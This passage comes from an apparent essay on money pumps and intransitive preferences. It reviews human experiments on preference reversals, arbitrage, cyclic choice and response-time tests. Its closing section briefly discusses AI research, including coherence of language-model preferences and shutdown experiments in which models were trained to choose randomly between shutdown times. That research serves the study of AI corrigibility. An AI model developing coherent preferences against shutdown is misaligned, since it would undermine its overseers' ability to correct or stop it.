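Redescribing the options is also much easier to defend here than it was for the coffee drinker. People disagree about whether the drinker may rationally care about having missed a free cup, but nobody thinks an agent who wants money must be indifferent between a machine that might pay and one that certainly won't.

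The objection that the agent was still learning can be tested, because learning doesn't excuse every choice. An agent that has seen R fail, and has no reason to think that R has changed, shouldn't choose it over S again. If it keeps going around the cycle and paying each time, learning can't be the explanation.

We can also test whether learning explains changes in choice by watching several agents at once. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) considers agents who share the same changing beliefs but may have different fixed preferences. Suppose one agent switches from a risky option to a safe one, while another does the reverse over the same period. Shared learning can't explain both switches, because the first requires the risky option to have become less promising and the second requires it to have become more promising.

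The objection works less well for the reasoner with the black box. Before it has asked the box anything, the reasoner is disposed to rank 2 above 1, 3 above 2, and 1 above 3, depending on which pair it considers first. If preferences are dispositions to rank options, as Gustafsson holds, it seems to have cyclic preferences and not only cyclic choices. It seems better to say that the comparisons themselves give the reasoner new information, so the three rankings belong to different states of knowledge. But then we can't determine an agent's preferences just by asking how it would compare each pair. Either way, the reasoner is safe only because it combines the answers before it pays for a full cycle.

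Arkes and colleagues go further and conclude from the foraging model that coherence can't be a universal standard of rational behaviour. An animal forced to make transitive choices between patches would be more likely to die. But this counts only against a rule that ignores the animal's reserves and fallback options. The animal could still have a coherent ranking of its chances of survival. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, suggests that no single correct theory of rationality can settle such disputes, and that whether a model should include transitivity depends on its purpose. A biologist recording which patch an animal visits may reasonably leave transitivity out, while someone asking whether the animal could be exploited needs to know what it is trying to achieve.

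### Trying things to find out what one prefers

People also explore to discover their own preferences. Suppose the woman with the Fabergé egg swaps it for the wedding album to see how she likes it, and a week later pays a dollar to swap back. She has the egg again but is a dollar poorer, which is the loss a money pump is supposed to cause. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she could have learned that week.

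Suppose she values the egg at 10 and a dollar at 0.1. She thinks that after a week she will value the album at either 13 or 6, with equal probability. If she keeps the album when she likes it and otherwise pays a dollar to get the egg back, her expected value is 11.45. That is more than 10, so the trial is a good idea, even though half the time she ends up with the egg and one dollar less. In this version, she has no preferential gap. She can rank all her plans and is only uncertain about the album, as the agent was about R.

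Thornley's policy would stop her from paying to swap back, leaving her with an album she values at 6. If she foresaw this, she wouldn't start the trial. Petersen's rule is better suited to learning because it applies to whole plans, and the plan of returning the album if it disappoints her was acceptable from the start. But Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences are stable. This is reasonable if she only learns during the week how much pleasure the album will give her, and less so if the week changes what she cares about. Krishna and Sadowski (2020), in *Information dependent Utilities And Beliefs*, model the second case with an agent that can contemplate how to evaluate its options, and whose choice of information affects its utilities as well as its beliefs.

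On Gustafsson's view, merely not having compared the egg with the album yet doesn't give her a gap. But it isn't obvious how much the comparison may include. If it includes only what she could work out now, she may have a gap today that a week with the album would close. If it includes any amount of further experience, there may be few gaps left, but she will then have preferences that she can't yet use to choose.

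If she knows that a week's trial will leave her no better able to rank the two, the trial has no value as information, and paying a dollar to get the egg back would be a sure loss.

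## How much incoherent choosers lose in practice

Philosophers designed the money pumps described so far to show what could happen to an incoherent agent. Few researchers have studied whether real people lose anything this way. Arkes and colleagues searched for articles on intransitive choice that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books. None of the 107 articles they found documents a person being continually exploited through cyclic preferences.

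They found little more evidence of harm from other kinds of incoherence. They found 200 publications on whether a new option can change someone's choice between two others, but none showed that such changes left people worse off. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They thought only one of the ten suggested studies deserved a closer look. Its participants had placed bets that violated the laws of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

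As Arkes and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that incoherent choosers lose nothing. Many researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to measure, and others may have looked for losses, found none, and been unable to publish the result.

### Choosing one bet but pricing another higher

There is more evidence on preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1971. They used pairs of bets such as these:

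- The safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot.

Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but asks $3 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot, and regards each price as exactly as good as the bet. These preferences violate strong acyclicity, because $3 is as good as the safe bet, which is better than the long shot, which is as good as $5, yet the person also prefers $5 to $3. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $5, give them the safe bet in exchange for it, and buy the safe bet back for $3. They end up with no bet and $2 less.

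Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people money, and all four used this kind of arbitrage.

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published the first of these experiments in 1985. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes the design. Participants chose between the two bets in each of six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated the task. In some groups, the experimenters used real money at the end of a run to carry out one round of arbitrage for each reversal. They hadn't warned anyone about the money pump, but had said that they might make any trade that fitted the participants' answers.

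| | Groups with arbitrage | Groups without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, first run | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Reversals per person, second run | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Average gap between the two prices, first run | $3.27 | $4.79 |
| Average gap between the two prices, second run | $1.77 | $3.41 |

Arkes and colleagues conclude that arbitrage reduced the cost of each reversal but not how often reversals occurred, whereas Braga sees a large reduction in their number. They can disagree because, as the table shows, reversals fell by a third with arbitrage and by only a ninth without it, but the arbitrage group started with more reversals and the two groups finished almost level.

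Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) got a much clearer result by repeating the arbitrage on the same pair of bets. When they allowed at most two transactions, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5. With no limit, it fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Most people also remembered the lesson on later pairs of bets. According to Braga, 29 of 83 participants reversed on their first pair, five of them on the second, and none on the third.

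In the experiment in *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the rate of preference reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after the ninth. Reversals also fell in hypothetical choices without arbitrage, even when the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In the fourth experiment, by Cherry and Shogren (2007), all but 2 of the 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds. Cherry and Shogren also found that teaching people about money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects, without taking any of their money.

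### What the participants learned

Nobody has found a person being money-pumped outside a laboratory. This could mean that incoherence is harmless, or that the threat of loss makes people coherent, leaving few victims to find. The first reading gets some support from a 2011 study, cited by Arkes and colleagues, of more than 800 people. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than the others. The arbitrage experiments favour the second reading, but only for losses that are immediate and obvious.

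The experiments also provide little evidence about agents who look ahead. Participants had to honour the prices they had stated, so they couldn't foresee the last trade and refuse it. Their setup therefore resembles the dean's pump against a myopic candidate more than the Upfront Money Pump.

It is also unclear whether the participants changed their preferences. Chu and Chu's participants never played the bets, so their preferences between the bets were irrelevant, as Braga notes. They only had to learn to state prices that ranked the bets the same way their choices did. Cherry and colleagues' participants became consistent by lowering their asking prices, which may only have corrected a pricing mistake.

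An experiment by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) suggests that preference reversals usually come from how people price bets. They asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of money. In some of the reversals, this sum lay between the prices people had given the two bets. Only 10% of those reversals involved a cycle of choices. In about two thirds, people took the sum over the long shot, although they had priced the long shot higher than the sum. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued bets in probabilities instead of money.

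People seldom get lessons like these in ordinary life. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, argue that people usually meet open money pumps only in confidence tricks. A simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protects them there, and someone can follow such a rule without having coherent preferences.

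Markets might still make people more consistent without anyone exploiting them. James Cox and David Grether (1996) had people sell each bet five times in an auction that paid the second-lowest price asked. When people chose the safe bet over the long shot, they at first priced the long shot higher 75% of the time, but this fell to 28%. Loomes and colleagues suspect that participants were partly copying the low prices they had just seen. Prices for long shots vary more, so copying would lower them more, and reversals would disappear even if nobody had learned what the bets were worth to them. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this in an experiment, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank over repeated markets, but preference reversals did not decline.

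There is also evidence in favour of markets from a field experiment that John List and Daniel Millimet ran with more than 800 people. In the abstract, which Cafe Hayek (2009) reprints, they describe the market as a catalyst for consistent preferences. So market experience may help with some kinds of inconsistency and not others.

### Losses without an exploiter

Incoherence can cost money even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Suppose a shopper buys coffee and tea in two successive weeks:

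| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $3 | $2 | 3 coffees, 1 tea | $11 | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $3 | 1 coffee, 3 teas | $11 | $9 |

Each week, the shopper buys the basket that costs $2 more than the other, as if they preferred it even at the higher price. If the shopper always prefers more coffee and tea to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both choices. If the goods keep, the shopper could have bought the baskets in the opposite order and paid $18 instead of $22 for the same four coffees and four teas. A trader who bought each basket in the week when it was cheaper and sold it to the shopper at the price from the week when it cost more would make the same $4.

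Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011) turned this into a measure, the money pump index. For two purchases x₁ and x₂ at prices p₁ and p₂, it is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂),

the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spent. Here it is 4/22, or about 18%. They applied the index to households' food purchases and found many violations of consistency, but most were small.

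This is better evidence about everyday costs than the arbitrage experiments, because the households were buying food for themselves at ordinary prices. But the index counts any change in circumstances as an inconsistency. If the shopper's guests in the first week drank only coffee, buying the baskets in the opposite order would not have helped. The index therefore measures how much money someone could extract from a shopper whose tastes stayed the same, and may exaggerate what real shoppers lose.

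### Whether people have cyclic preferences

People may escape money pumps because they rarely have cyclic preferences. In a 1969 study, Tversky offered people each pair of gambles 20 times and found that some people usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that such patterns don't show that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

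Their example is a thesis adviser who meets a student three times a week at one of three places. The adviser prefers whichever place is closest to the classroom where they have just taught. The three classrooms give three rankings: A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. These majorities form a cycle, even though the adviser's ranking is transitive every day.

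If choices come from a varying mixture of transitive rankings, they must satisfy a triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time, violates it despite looking more consistent. This person must rank A above B and B above C at once at least 80% of the time, so a transitive chooser would take A over C at least that often. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found violations of the inequality only about as often as chance would produce them.

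However, someone with cyclic preferences who chooses wrongly a third of the time would produce exactly the adviser's pattern and pass the test. Someone with one fixed transitive ranking can also fail it if they make more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

A varying ranking can also be expensive. Suppose a person's ranking changes at random among the adviser's three before each offer, and they always pay a penny to swap to an option they currently prefer. If they start with A, and someone offers C, then B, then A again, they will pay for all three swaps with probability 8/27, about 30%. The adviser gets a shorter walk for each penny, but if the person's ranking changes only with their mood, and they won't use the option until the trading is over, then after all three swaps they have paid three pennies for what they already had.

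### Lotteries that behave like dice

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tried to produce cycles that noise couldn't explain. They started from a paradox that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. Imagine three investment portfolios, each with three equally likely results, like three-sided dice:

| Portfolio | Possible results |
|---|---|
| A | $4m, $4m, $1m |
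| B | $3m, $3m, $3m |
| C | $5m, $2m, $2m |

A does better than B with probability 2/3, and B does better than C with probability 2/3. C does better than A if C yields $5m, which has probability 1/3, or if C yields $2m and A yields $1m, which has probability 2/9, for a total of 5/9. The portfolios therefore form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to do better than the next, although all three are worth $3m on average.

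A broker who earns a bonus for picking the better performer of two portfolios should therefore choose in a circle. The broker's preferences are still coherent, since the broker always prefers the larger chance of a bonus. C is a good choice against A and a bad one against B, just as the canteen's fish was a good choice on some days and a bad one on Mondays. But an investor who keeps the portfolio's earnings has no such reason to care which portfolio is more likely to earn more.

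Butler and Pogrebna adapted these portfolios into sets of three lotteries and asked 100 students to choose between every pair in each set. The students did this twice, and each was paid according to one randomly drawn answer. The set that produced the most cycles was:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

About 60% of the students made cyclic choices each time. The share averaged 26.5% across the ten sets based on the paradox, compared with 6% for a set modelled on the traditional preference-reversal bets.

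X is more likely than not to beat Y, Y to beat Z, and Z to beat X, but most of the cycles ran the other way, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. So the students weren't mostly picking the likelier winner. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people comparing a long shot with a sure sum focus on the size of the prize. They also cite eye-tracking research in which people comparing two gambles paid more attention to the probabilities.

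Several features of the data suggest that the cycles aren't just noise. A mixture of transitive rankings can't produce cycles more than about 30% of the time. The students who changed their answers least between the two rounds had more cycles than the others. When the students ranked all three lotteries together, they put the certain £10 first 48.5% of the time, but chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time when those were the only two options. Anyone who ranks it first must rank it above Z, so no single mixture of transitive rankings fits both figures.

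But the students' rankings may have depended on which lotteries they were shown, and Michael Birnbaum has argued that varying transitive rankings combined with errors could explain the cycles. The students also never had to trade, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have taken their money.

### Using response times to separate preference from noise

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the time people take to choose as evidence of whether cycles are only mistakes. People tend to choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they are nearly indifferent, so if cycles were only mistakes, at least some of the choices in them should be slow.

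The exact test shows that a person prefers x to y on average if, among the decisions made before any given deadline, they chose x at least as often as y, and more often for at least one deadline. Its only assumption about errors is that they average out to zero. It also allows for choosers like the adviser, whose rankings vary. The adviser's average walking distances to the three places can't form a cycle, even though the majorities of choices do.

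One participant in an older experiment chose repeatedly between pairs of three gambles: a 41% chance of $400, a 38% chance of $425, and a 35% chance of $450. The participant chose the first over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the third over the first 60% of the time. Response times confirmed all three preferences. Another participant's choices also formed a cycle, but the response times did not settle one of the preferences, so the test was inconclusive.

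Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two datasets, with 60 and 30 participants. For an average participant, the test determined every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first dataset and 54% in the second. Of those cycles, 19% in the first dataset and 14% in the second were real violations of transitivity. In the second dataset, this share ranged from none to half across participants.

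The violations typically resemble the coffee drinker's. People repeatedly accept a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, until the prize is much smaller and the chance much better. Then they switch straight back to the first gamble because they prefer its larger prize.

This is the best evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences, though it relies on the link between speed and strength of preference. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations of transitivity with the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. But people were much more transitive when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole, so cyclic preferences may depend on how people see the options. If so, someone about to lose money might be able to avoid the loss by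 looking at the options differently, without planning ahead.

### Transitivity in language models

Researchers have started to ask the same question about language models, partly because of the argument that capable agents will become coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models many pairs of described outcomes and asked which outcome they preferred in each. More capable models had fewer cycles, and a utility function fitted their answers better. This is some evidence that coherence increases with capability, but it doesn't show that the models became coherent to avoid losses, since nobody was exploiting them. Forcing a model to pick one of two outcomes also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap unless the test includes slightly improved versions of the outcomes. The order of the options can affect the answers too, as it did in some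 of the shutdown experiments by Thornley and co-authors. In those experiments, the researchers also trained models to choose more randomly between shutdown times, so training doesn't have to make models more coherent. A model that answers consistently about hypothetical outcomes might still accept a losing series of trades, which researchers could test by offering it the trades.
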